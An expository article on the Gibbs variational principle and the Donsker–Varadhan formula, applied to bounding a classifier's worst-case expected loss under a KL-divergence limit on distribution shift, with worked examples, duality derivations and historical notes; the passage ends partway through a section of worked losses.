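# The Gibbs Variational Principle and Worst-Case Expected Loss under a KL Constraint

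## Expected loss when the data change

The Gibbs variational principle is an identity in probability theory, with roots in statistical mechanics, that relates an exponential average of a quantity to its ordinary averages under other probability distributions. One use in statistics and machine learning is to bound a model's average loss on data that differ from its test data. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Given a limit on that divergence, the principle identifies the distribution with the highest average loss, and that loss is an upper bound for every other distribution within the limit.

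Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of its test data, which come from a distribution $P$. How high can its error rate be when it is later used on data from an unknown distribution $Q$?

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites results in vision, language modelling and question answering where even state-of-the-art models perform much worse when the data distribution changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the healthy samples from the diseased ones almost perfectly, but the two groups also differed in age, diet and hormone levels, so the result meant little for real patients.

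With no limit on $Q$, the worst-case error rate of the 5% classifier is 100%, because $Q$ might contain only cases it gets wrong. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini et al., 2026) calls estimating performance on new data ill-posed when the new distribution can differ arbitrarily from the old one. A useful bound therefore requires restricting $Q$.

### Risk and the density ratio

A loss function $\ell$ scores the model on one data point $z=(x,y)$, an input together with its correct label. For a classifier, the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of $\ell$ under a given distribution. With the zero-one loss it equals the error rate, so a 5% error rate under $P$ means $E_P[\ell]=0.05$. A real test gives only the average over a finite sample, called the empirical risk, but for now we treat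 the 5% as exact. The model stays fixed, and only the distribution changes.

To compare $Q$ with $P$ point by point, one uses the density ratio $dQ/dP$, which states how many times more likely a data point is under $Q$ than under $P$. The ratio exists when $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every set of data points with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. In short, $Q$ gives no weight to what $P$ rules out. Multiplying and dividing by $P(z)$ then turns the unknown risk into an average under the known distribution:

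$$E_Q[\ell]=\sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(z)=\sum_z P(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,\ell(z)=E_P\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}\,\ell\right].$$

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The ratio is never negative, and its average under $P$ is 1 because the probabilities under $Q$ add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of the classifier's test photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, and it misclassifies 2.5% of the day photographs and 15% of the night photographs. The overall error rate is $0.8\times0.025+0.2\times0.15=5\%$, with day errors contributing 2 percentage points and night errors 3. If night photographs make up half of the new data and nothing else changes, the density ratio is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for a day photograph and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for a night photograph. Weighting the two contributions by these ratios gives a new error rate of $0.625\times2\%+2.5\times3\%=8.75\%$.

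This correction is called importance weighting, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira (2000). It needs an estimate of the density ratio, which requires some information about $Q$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, report that such estimates deteriorate badly when the two distributions are far apart, and that the weighted average is unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples.

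A worst-case analysis uses the same identity but treats the ratio as unknown. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu and Hong make this change of variable explicitly, replacing a search over distributions with a search over non-negative functions whose mean under $P$ is 1. The analysis must also limit how uneven the ratio can be, because absolute continuity alone allows too many ratios. For example, if the error rate under $P$ is 5%, a ratio of 20 on every error and 0 on every correct answer has mean $0.05\times20=1$ and raises the error rate to 100%.

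### KL divergence

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$, also called relative entropy, is the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$D(Q\|P)=E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right]=E_P\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. The second form shows that the divergence is never negative, because $r\log r$ is convex in $r$ and so, by Jensen's inequality, its average is at least its value at the average ratio, which is $1\log1=0$. Equality holds only when $Q=P$. If $Q$ assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$, the divergence is infinite by convention. The KL ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every $Q$ with $D(Q\|P)\le\rho$.

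Two coins are enough for a first calculation. Let the coin $P$ come up "error" 5% of the time and the coin $Q$ 10% of the time. Then

$$D(Q\|P)=0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}=0.06931-0.04866\approx0.0207.$$

Swapping the arguments changes the value:

$$D(P\|Q)=0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.10}+0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.90}=-0.03466+0.05136\approx0.0167.$$

The gap between the two directions can be far larger. If $Q$ assigns probability zero to "error", $D(Q\|P)$ is $\log(1/0.95)=0.051$ nats while $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite. Because the KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order of its arguments, a statement that two distributions lie "within 0.02 nats" is incomplete without that order.

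One way to judge the size of a divergence in nats is by how many observations it takes to tell the two distributions apart. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) prove Stein's lemma, which applies to tests that use $n$ independent observations to decide whether the data came from $P$ or $Q$. Among tests that reliably recognise data from $Q$, the best one mistakes data from $P$ for data from $Q$ with a probability that shrinks roughly like $e^{-nD(Q\|P)}$. As a rule of thumb, reducing that probability to one in a thousand takes about $\log(1000)/0.0207\approx330$ tosses of the coins above, or about 410 if the coins exchange roles. A shift of 0.02 nats is small by this standard, but it is enough to double an error rate of 5%.

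The coins record only whether the classifier errs, so the divergence between two distributions over data points is at least as large as the divergence between their coins, and often much larger. In the photograph example, $D(Q\|P)=0.5\log0.625+0.5\log2.5=0.223$ nats, although coins with error rates of 5% and 8.75% are only 0.012 nats apart. Most of that shift replaces correctly classified day photographs with correctly classified night photographs. A shift that moved weight only from correct answers to errors could reach an error rate of 25% at about the same divergence (0.225 nats). A bound that holds for the whole ball must cover this case too, so it can be well above the model's actual error rate after the shift.

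### The log-moment generating function and tilting

Exponential tilting is a way of reweighting $P$ towards high losses. Choose a number $\lambda\ge0$, the tilt, and multiply the probability of each data point by $e^{\lambda\ell(z)}$. The results no longer add up to 1, so divide them by their total. The tilted distribution $P_\lambda$ thus has the density ratio

$$\frac{dP_\lambda}{dP}(z)=\frac{e^{\lambda\ell(z)}}{E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]}=e^{\lambda\ell(z)-\psi(\lambda)},\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\log E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}].$$

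The function $\psi$ is the log-moment generating function of the loss. In *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure*, Zou, Perlaza and colleagues (2023) call it the log-partition function, a term from physics. $\psi(\lambda)$ is finite for every $\lambda$ when the loss is bounded, but it can be infinite when very large losses are too likely.

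Consider a loss with three possible values: 0 with probability 0.7, 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.1. The risk is 0.4. For $\lambda=1$ the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1=2.718$ and $e^2=7.389$, which turn the three probabilities into 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739. Their total is 1.983, so $\psi(1)=\log1.983=0.684$. Dividing by the total gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, and the risk rises to 1.02. Other tilts work the same way:

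| Tilt λ | Probability of loss 0 | Probability of loss 1 | Probability of loss 2 | Risk | ψ(λ) | Divergence from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.671 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.684 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 2.033 | 1.213 |

The last column can be computed from the tilted risk and $\psi(\lambda)$, without another sum over the three values. The logarithm of the density ratio is $\lambda\ell-\psi(\lambda)$, so its average under $P_\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the tilted risk, minus $\psi(\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$ this is $1.020-0.684$, which gives 0.335 when computed from the unrounded values.

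The risk in the table rises with every step, and this holds for any loss that is not constant. Differentiating $\psi$ gives

$$\psi'(\lambda)=\frac{E_P[\ell\,e^{\lambda\ell}]}{E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]}=E_{P_\lambda}[\ell],$$

so the slope of the log-moment generating function is the risk under the tilted distribution, and at $\lambda=0$ it is the original risk. A second differentiation gives the variance of the loss under $P_\lambda$, which is positive, and hence the slope keeps increasing. The probability of a loss of 1 behaves less simply: it rises at first and then falls. A data point gains weight as $\lambda$ grows only while its loss exceeds the current risk, and just before $\lambda=1$ the risk passes 1. For very large $\lambda$ nearly all the weight sits on the highest loss.

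With only two outcomes, every reweighting towards errors is a tilt, and tilting the 5% coin with $\lambda=0.747$ gives the 10% coin. With three or more outcomes, tilts are a small family of the possible reweightings, but they matter here because the worst case within a KL ball is one of them. Amoukou and colleagues also use tilting, but they put input features in the exponent instead of the loss and choose the coefficients so that the average features of the reweighted old data match those of the new data.

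### Which changes a KL ball allows

Researchers commonly sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and used on cartoons. Under label shift, or target shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

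Importance weighting usually starts from one of the first two assumptions, and the right one depends on the field. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs are prevalent in computer vision, whereas in tabular data the relation between input and label often changes, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A KL ball on the joint distribution, which is where Zou and colleagues place it, limits the size of the shift without fixing its kind. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into two parts:

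$$D(Q\|P)=D(Q_X\|P_X)+E_{x\sim Q_X}\!\left[D(Q_{Y|x}\|P_{Y|x})\right].$$

The second term is zero under pure covariate shift, and the first is zero under pure concept shift. Splitting the joint distribution by label first isolates label shift in the same way. The ball contains all three kinds of shift, alone or combined, as long as the total divergence is at most $\rho$.

A KL ball around $P$ allows concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, only where $P$ already leaves more than one label possible. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which the inputs keep their distribution and every label flips, so that all cats become dogs. Suppose that under $P$ each input has one label with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%, and that the classifier always picks the likelier one. Flipping the labels raises its error rate from 5% to 95%, at a divergence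 of $0.9\log19=2.65$ nats, so a ball with a smaller radius excludes the flip. But if $P$ gives every input a single certain label, any relabelling gives positive probability to an input-label pair that has probability zero under $P$, so no KL ball of finite radius contains it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) models labels as random for a related reason, because in practice labels are noisy and hidden variables affect both input and label.

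For the classifier, we want to find the largest value of $E_Q[\ell]$ among all $Q$ with $D(Q\|P)\le\rho$. Finding it requires the reference distribution $P$ or a sample from it, a loss $\ell$, and a radius $\rho$, which Hu and Hong call the index of ambiguity. The test data provide the sample and the model's purpose determines the loss, but choosing the radius requires a judgement about data that nobody has seen yet.

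## The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker–Varadhan formula

The worst case in a KL ball is easier to find if we drop the limit on the divergence and instead maximize the expected loss minus the divergence from $P$. A distribution far from $P$ then does better than $P$ only if it raises the expected loss by more than its divergence. The Gibbs variational principle gives the largest value this difference can take over all distributions.

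Let $f$ be a real-valued function of the data point. For the bounds on risk it will be the loss multiplied by a tilt. The Gibbs formula is

$$\log E_P[e^f]=\sup_Q\,\{E_Q[f]-D(Q\|P)\},$$

where $Q$ ranges over all distributions for which $D(Q\|P)$ is finite and $E_Q[f]$ exists. The supremum is the least upper bound, and it equals the maximum whenever some $Q$ reaches it. The formula also holds when $E_P[e^f]$ is infinite, in which case both sides are infinite.

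In the Donsker–Varadhan formula the divergence and the log-exponential average change places:

$$D(Q\|P)=\sup_f\,\{E_Q[f]-\log E_P[e^f]\}.$$

Here $f$ ranges over all bounded measurable functions, and the supremum is the same if unbounded functions with finite $E_P[e^f]$ are also allowed. The formula holds even when $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. In that case, $Q$ gives probability $q>0$ to some event that has probability 0 under $P$. Let $f$ equal a constant $c$ on that event and 0 elsewhere. The expression in braces is then $cq$, which grows without bound as $c$ increases, so the supremum is infinite and matches the divergence, which is infinite by convention.

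The physics paper *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* presents the formulas as a complementary pair and calls $\log E_P[e^f]$ and $D(Q\|P)$ conjugate convex functions. For a function $g$ of one number, the convex conjugate at slope $s$ is the supremum over $x$ of $sx-g(x)$, the greatest height of the line $sx$ above $g$. Taking the conjugate twice gives back $g$ if $g$ is convex and has no irregular jumps. In the two formulas, $Q$ replaces $x$, $f$ replaces the slope $s$, and the average $E_Q[f]$ replaces the product $sx$.

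The Gibbs formula, where $f$ is fixed and $Q$ varies, applies when we have a loss function and a reference distribution but no knowledge of future data. If we instead have two distributions, or samples from them, and want to know how far apart they are, we can use the Donsker–Varadhan formula, in which any choice of $f$ gives a lower bound on the divergence.

### One identity behind both formulas

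Suppose that $E_P[e^f]$ is finite, and let $P^*$ be the tilted distribution with density ratio $dP^*/dP=e^f/E_P[e^f]$. This is the tilting of the previous section with $f$ in place of $\lambda\ell$. Since $e^f$ is always positive, $P^*$ rules out exactly the events that $P$ rules out, so any $Q$ with a density ratio to $P$ also has one to $P^*$. Density ratios multiply:

$$\frac{dQ}{dP}=\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\cdot\frac{dP^*}{dP}.$$

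Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of the last factor is $f-\log E_P[e^f]$:

$$\log\frac{dQ}{dP}=\log\frac{dQ}{dP^*}+f-\log E_P[e^f].$$

Now average both sides under $Q$. The left side becomes $D(Q\|P)$ and the first term on the right becomes $D(Q\|P^*)$. Rearranging gives

$$\log E_P[e^f]=E_Q[f]-D(Q\|P)+D(Q\|P^*).$$

This holds for every $Q$ with finite $D(Q\|P)$ and finite $E_Q[f]$. The left side does not depend on $Q$, and the term $D(Q\|P^*)$ on the right is never negative, so $E_Q[f]-D(Q\|P)$ is at most $\log E_P[e^f]$. The gap is exactly $D(Q\|P^*)$, which is zero only when $Q=P^*$. The tilted distribution $P^*$ is therefore the unique maximiser, provided that $D(P^*\|P)$ and $E_{P^*}[f]$ are finite, as they are for every bounded $f$.

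The three-point loss from the previous section (0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) shows the identity at work. With $f=\ell$, the left side is $\psi(1)=0.684$. Four candidates for $Q$ give the following values, each rounded separately:

| Distribution Q | Expected loss | D(Q‖P) | Expected loss minus D(Q‖P) | Gap D(Q‖P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.284 |
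| Equal weight on 0, 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 0.676 | 0.009 |
| Tilted distribution P* | 1.020 | 0.335 | 0.684 | 0 |
| All weight on 2 | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 0.987 |

The last two columns add up to 0.684 in every row, up to rounding. Equal weights do almost as well as the maximiser because the two distributions are almost the same. Putting all the weight on the highest loss does worse than leaving $P$ alone, because it raises the expected loss by 1.6 units but adds 2.3 nats of divergence.

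The Donsker–Varadhan formula follows from the same identity. Keep $Q$ fixed and write

$$E_Q[f]-\log E_P[e^f]=D(Q\|P)-D(Q\|P^*).$$

The left side is at most $D(Q\|P)$ for every $f$, with equality when tilting $P$ by $f$ produces $Q$. This happens when $f$ is $\log(dQ/dP)$ plus any constant, since the constant cancels on the left. If the log-ratio is unbounded, truncating it above and below gives bounded functions for which the left side comes arbitrarily close to the supremum.

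### A bound on the risk after a shift

Put $f=\lambda\ell$ with $\lambda>0$ in the Gibbs formula, keep only the inequality, and divide by $\lambda$. The result is the basic shift bound:

$$E_Q[\ell]\le\frac{D(Q\|P)+\log E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]}{\lambda}.$$

The right side depends on $Q$ only through its divergence from $P$, so one calculation applies to every distribution with that divergence or less, whatever kind of shift produced it.

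For the three-point loss, the equal-weight distribution has a divergence of 0.324 and a true risk of exactly 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ the bound is $(0.324+0.264)/0.5=1.18$. At $\lambda=1$ it is 1.01, and at $\lambda=2$ it is 1.18 again. At $\lambda=0.1$ it is 3.67, which is uninformative because no loss exceeds 2. The bounds differ because each exceeds the true risk by $D(Q\|P_\lambda)/\lambda$, where $P_\lambda$ is the distribution with tilt $\lambda$. This follows from dividing the gap identity by $\lambda$. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, but the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound depends on how much divergence one allows.

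The excess can be large. In the photograph example, the error rate rose to 8.75% at a divergence of 0.223 nats. With $\lambda=1.846$, close to the best choice, the bound on the error rate is $(0.223+0.236)/1.846=24.9\%$. This exceeds the actual rate by 16 percentage points, which is $D(Q\|P_\lambda)/\lambda=0.298/1.846$. The distribution $P_\lambda$ is the one from the previous section with an error rate of 25%, obtained by moving weight only from correct answers to errors.

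Using $-\ell$ in place of $\ell$ gives a lower bound on the risk after the shift, again for every $\lambda>0$:

$$E_Q[\ell]\ge-\frac{D(Q\|P)+\log E_P[e^{-\lambda\ell}]}{\lambda}.$$

For distributions within 0.072 nats of the three-point $P$, the upper bound on the risk at $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.671, and the tilted distribution in the earlier table attains it. The lower bound at $\lambda=0.75$ is $(0.202-0.072)/0.75=0.174$. So the risk, which is 0.4 under $P$, lies between 0.174 and 0.671 for all of them. The interval extends further above 0.4 than below it because $P$ already puts most of its weight on the lowest loss, which leaves the risk less room to fall than to rise.

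### Infinite exponential moments and missing maximisers

For an unbounded loss, $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ may be finite for small $\lambda$ and infinite for larger ones. Suppose the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under $P$. Then $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ equals $1/(1-\lambda)$ for $\lambda<1$ and is infinite for $\lambda\ge 1$. The shift bound still applies for $\lambda<1$. At $\lambda=0.35$, it shows that the mean loss after a shift of 0.1 nats is at most 1.52.

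The Gibbs formula still holds at $\lambda=1$, where both sides are infinite. To see that the right side is infinite, let the loss under $Q$ be exponential with a higher mean $m$. The divergence is $m-1-\log m$, so the expected loss exceeds it by $1+\log m$, which is 3.3 for a mean of 10 and 5.6 for a mean of 100. For a general $f$, the argument applies the formula to $\min(f,n)$ and lets $n$ increase. The difference between expected value and divergence then grows without bound along the sequence of maximisers. If the tail of the loss decays only like a power, $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the upper bound is never finite. The lower bound does not have this problem, since $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ is at most 1 for any non-negative loss.

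Sometimes no distribution attains the supremum even when $E_P[e^f]$ is finite. Buhai (2026), in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, states the extra condition that rules this out: $E_P[|f|e^f]$ must also be finite. This condition fails, for example, when $f=\ell$ and the loss takes the values $n=1,2,3,\dots$ with probabilities proportional to $e^{-n}/n^2$. Multiplying by $e^n$ leaves weights proportional to $1/n^2$, which have a finite sum, and $\log E_P[e^\ell]$ is about 1.392. But under the tilted distribution, the expected loss is proportional to the sum of $1/n$, which diverges. The tilted distribution's KL divergence from $P$ is also infinite, so the difference between the two is undefined.

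Other distributions still come arbitrarily close to 1.392. Conditioning the tilted distribution on losses of at most 10 gives a difference of 1.333, and raising the cut-off to 100 gives 1.386. The gap identity applies to each of these distributions, and none reaches 1.392 because no $Q$ with finite terms equals $P^*$. The shift bound still holds because it uses only the inequality.

In the Donsker–Varadhan formula, too, the supremum can fail to be attained by any finite $f$. Suppose the coin $P$ comes up "error" 5% of the time and $Q$ never does. The best $f$ would be $\log(dQ/dP)$, which is minus infinity on an error. With $f=-5$ on an error and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 0.0509 nats, compared with a true divergence of 0.0513. Lowering $f$ further on an error brings the result arbitrarily close to the true divergence.

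### Energy, entropy and free energy

In statistical mechanics the points are states of a physical system, each with an energy $H$, and the system is in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$. Setting $f=-H/T$ in the Gibbs formula and multiplying by $-T$ turns the supremum into an infimum, the greatest lower bound:

$$-T\log E_P[e^{-H/T}]=\inf_Q\,\{E_Q[H]+T\,D(Q\|P)\}.$$

The quantity $-D(Q\|P)$ is the entropy of $Q$ relative to $P$, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. The expression in braces is therefore mean energy minus temperature times entropy, which physicists call the free energy. Its minimiser is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, which weights each state by $e^{-H/T}$. Lowering the temperature reduces the weight on the entropy term, so the minimiser moves from near $P$ toward the lowest-energy states.

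To translate this into losses, set $H=-\ell$, so that a high loss corresponds to a low energy, and write $\beta$ for the temperature:

$$\beta\log E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}]=\sup_Q\,\{E_Q[\ell]-\beta\,D(Q\|P)\}.$$

The left side is the entropic risk, and $\beta=1/\lambda$ is the penalty per nat of divergence, in units of loss. For the three-point loss, the entropic risk is 0.527 at $\beta=2$, 0.684 at $\beta=1$ and 1.017 at $\beta=0.5$. The entropic risk falls towards the ordinary risk, 0.4, as $\beta$ grows, and rises towards the highest loss, 2, as $\beta$ shrinks.

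The mathematics carries over completely, but the physical mechanism doesn't. A gas exchanges heat with its surroundings and settles into the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution at a temperature that a thermometer can measure. No similar process drives a model's future data towards the tilted distribution, which is only the worst case for a given KL penalty. That penalty is either chosen directly or determined by the chosen radius. In physics, the reference distribution $P$ usually weights all states equally, or in proportion to volume, while for a model it describes where the test data came from.

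### Who proved what

The oldest version comes from physics. In *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902), Gibbs added the logarithm of the probability density to the energy $H$ divided by a positive constant $T$. Theorem III of Chapter XI states that the average of this sum is lower under the canonical distribution with that constant (now called the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution) than under any other distribution. His densities are relative to volume in the space of positions and momenta, so volume takes the place of $P$. In modern notation, the theorem is the Gibbs formula with $f=-H/T$, although Kullback and Leibler introduced their divergence only in 1951. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) proves the abstract version for bounded $f$ and also describes it as essentially Gibbs's own principle.

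Kullback's inequality, from the 1950s, is a lower bound on the divergence between two distributions of a real-valued quantity in terms of its mean. Applied to the loss, with $\psi$ its log-moment generating function, it reads

$$D(Q\|P)\ge\sup_\lambda\,\{\lambda E_Q[\ell]-\psi(\lambda)\}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula with $f$ restricted to multiples of the loss, so it gives a lower bound on the divergence instead of an equality. For positive $\lambda$, rearranging the shift bound to isolate the divergence gives the same inequality. In the photograph example, the lower bound is 0.012 nats, which is the divergence between the two coins, while the actual divergence is 0.223 nats.

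Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan studied the behavior of random processes over long times in four papers, published from 1975 to 1983 under the title *Asymptotic Evaluation of Certain Markov Process Expectations for Large Time*. The first paper includes the supremum over functions as an auxiliary result, written with $u=e^f$, where $u$ is continuous and lies between two positive constants. They proved one direction with Jensen's inequality. For the other, they cut off the density ratio $dQ/dP$ above at $n$ and below at $1/n$ and let $n$ grow.

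Imre Csiszár's paper of 1975, *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, deals with a constrained problem: among the distributions in a given convex set, find the one with the smallest divergence from $P$. This minimiser is the information projection of $P$ onto the set. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, notes that it is unique if the set is also closed in variation, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences under total variation distance. The gap identity supplies the simplest example. Take all $Q$ with the same expected value of $f$ as $P^*$, write the identity once for $Q$ and once for $P^*$, and subtract:

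$$D(Q\|P)=D(P^*\|P)+D(Q\|P^*).$$

The equation resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. It implies that no distribution with the same expected value of $f$ has a lower divergence than $P^*$.

Paul Dupuis and Richard Ellis use the Gibbs formula as a basic tool in *A Weak Convergence Approach to the Theory of Large Deviations* (1997), a book on how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. They prove it for bounded functions using the same decomposition into divergences, and reserve the name Donsker–Varadhan for the supremum over functions.

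Many authors do not make that distinction. Buhai cites Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 paper for the Gibbs variational principle in his literature survey, and in an appendix calls the supremum over distributions the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) uses "Donsker–Varadhan variational principle" for the change of measure behind PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply the Gibbs formula to distributions over models.

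There is even a third formula under the same name. *Accelerating Constrained Sampling* (2025) uses "Donsker–Varadhan variational formula" for a result about Markov processes, which move at random and whose next step depends only on their current state. Over a long run, such a process spends a certain share of its time in each region. A rate function $I(\nu)$ measures how unlikely it is that these shares follow a given distribution $\nu$, and the formula expresses it as

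$$I(\nu)=\sup_{u>0}\left\{-\int\frac{\mathcal{L}u}{u}\,d\nu\right\},$$

where the operator $\mathcal{L}$ describes the expected rate of change of a function $u$ along the process. This is close to the main subject of the 1975 papers, but it involves the dynamics of a process, which a comparison of two fixed distributions does not have. The variable under the supremum is a more reliable guide than the name: a distribution $Q$ in the Gibbs formula, a function $f$ in the formula for the divergence, and a positive function $u$ together with $\mathcal{L}$ in the formula for Markov processes.

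## The worst-case distribution within a KL budget

For a given radius $\rho$, the shift bound of the previous section holds at every positive tilt, but some tilts give much lower bounds than others. We now find the lowest bound and ask whether any distribution in the KL ball attains it.

The constrained problem is to maximise $E_Q[\ell]$ over all $Q$ with $D(Q\|P)\le\rho$, for a fixed radius $\rho$. The supremum, whether or not some $Q$ attains it, is the KL worst-case risk $R(\rho)$. The penalised problem is to maximise $E_Q[\ell]-\beta D(Q\|P)$ over all $Q$, for a fixed temperature $\beta$. By the Gibbs formula, its value is the entropic risk, and its maximiser, where one exists, is the tilted distribution with $\lambda=1/\beta$.

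The entropic risk alone does not bound the expected loss after a shift, because it is the maximiser's expected loss minus a penalty. For the three-point loss (0, 1 or 2) at $\beta=1$, the entropic risk is 0.684, but the maximiser's expected loss is 1.020. Adding back $\beta\rho$, the largest penalty that a distribution in the ball can incur, gives a bound for the whole ball.

### From the density ratio to a single variable

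Hu and Hong reach the same bound by treating the density ratio $r=dQ/dP$ as the unknown:

$$\max_{r\ge0}\;E_P[\ell r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[r\log r]\le\rho,\quad E_P[r]=1.$$

There is one unknown per data point, so infinitely many for continuous data. But the objective is linear in $r$, and any mixture of two permitted ratios is also permitted, which makes this a convex problem. Attach a multiplier $\beta\ge0$ to the budget to form the Lagrangian:

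$$L(\beta,r)=E_P[\ell r]-\beta\left(E_P[r\log r]-\rho\right).$$

If $r$ is within the budget, the minimum of $L$ over $\beta\ge0$ is $E_P[\ell r]$, reached at $\beta=0$. If $r$ exceeds the budget, $L$ falls without limit as $\beta$ grows. The constrained problem is therefore equivalent to minimising $L$ over $\beta$ for each $r$, then maximising the result over $r$. Hu and Hong maximise over $r$ first. Changing the order cannot lower the value, because for every $\beta$ the maximum of $L$ over $r$ is at least $E_P[\ell r]$ for each $r$ within the budget.

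With $\beta$ fixed and positive, and a second multiplier $\nu$ for the condition $E_P[r]=1$, setting the derivative to zero at each data point gives

$$\ell-\beta(\log r+1)+\nu=0.$$

So $\log r$ is $\ell/\beta$ plus a constant, and the condition that $r$ has mean 1 determines the constant. The result is the tilted distribution, $r=e^{\ell/\beta}/E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}]$. Substituting it into $L$ leaves a problem in one variable, the dual:

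$$R(\rho)\le\min_{\beta\ge0}h(\beta),\qquad h(\beta)=\beta\rho+\beta\log E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}].$$

When the exponential average is infinite, $h$ is also infinite. At $\beta=0$, $h$ is defined as its limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, which is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero under $P$ (roughly, the highest loss). For positive $\beta$, $h(\beta)$ is the shift bound at $\lambda=1/\beta$ with the divergence replaced by the full radius.

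### The optimal temperature uses the whole budget

The gap identity shows when the inequality becomes an equality. Applied to $f=\ell/\beta$ and multiplied by $\beta$, it gives

$$h(\beta)-E_Q[\ell]=\beta\left(\rho-D(Q\|P)\right)+\beta\,D(Q\|P_{1/\beta}).$$

The first term on the right is the unused part of the budget and the second is the divergence from the tilted distribution, both priced at $\beta$. Neither is negative for a $Q$ in the ball. Both are zero only if $Q$ is the tilted distribution and its divergence from $P$ is exactly $\rho$. Differentiating $h$ leads to the same condition:

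$$h'(\beta)=\rho-D(P_{1/\beta}\|P).$$

If the slope of $h$ is zero at a positive $\beta$, the tilted distribution at that $\beta$ uses the whole budget and its expected loss equals $h(\beta)$. It is then the unique worst case. This is the core of Hu and Hong's strong duality theorem, under which the order of the two optimisations can be swapped without changing the optimal value.

In terms of the tilt, the condition is $\lambda\psi'(\lambda)-\psi(\lambda)=\rho$, where $\psi$ is the log-moment generating function. The left side increases with $\lambda$, because its derivative is $\lambda\psi''(\lambda)$, so there is at most one positive solution. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) solve this equation graphically by drawing the line from $(0,-\rho)$ that is tangent to $\psi$ at a positive $\lambda$. The point of contact gives the tilt, and the slope of the tangent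 is the worst-case risk. The table of tilts for the three-point loss is therefore also a table of worst cases. For example, its row for $\lambda=1$ gives $R(0.335)=1.020$.

For the classifier with a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.1 nats, $h(\beta)=0.1\beta+\beta\log(0.95+0.05e^{1/\beta})$:

| Temperature β | Error rate of tilted distribution | Its divergence from P (nats) | Bound h(β) |
|---|---|---|---|
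| 2 | 8.0% | 0.008 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.043 | 18.2% |
| 0.725 | 17.3% | 0.100 | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 0.283 | 18.9% |

At $\beta=1$ the tilted distribution uses less than half the KL budget, and at $\beta=0.5$ it exceeds the budget. At the minimiser, $\beta=0.725$, its error rate equals the bound. The minimising temperature is also the rate at which the worst-case error grows with the radius, $R'(\rho)=\beta$, so raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.11 nats adds about 0.7 percentage points.

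### Three losses worked out

With the zero-one loss, the tilt multiplies the weight of every error by 3.46 and that of every correct answer by 0.871. In the photograph example, night photographs rise only from 20% to 25% of the data, but their error rate rises from 15% to 41%, and the error rate among day photographs rises from 2.5% to 9.2%. This worst case is quite unlike the shift towards night photographs considered earlier. Producing it would take something like a new camera fault, or harder cases both day and night.

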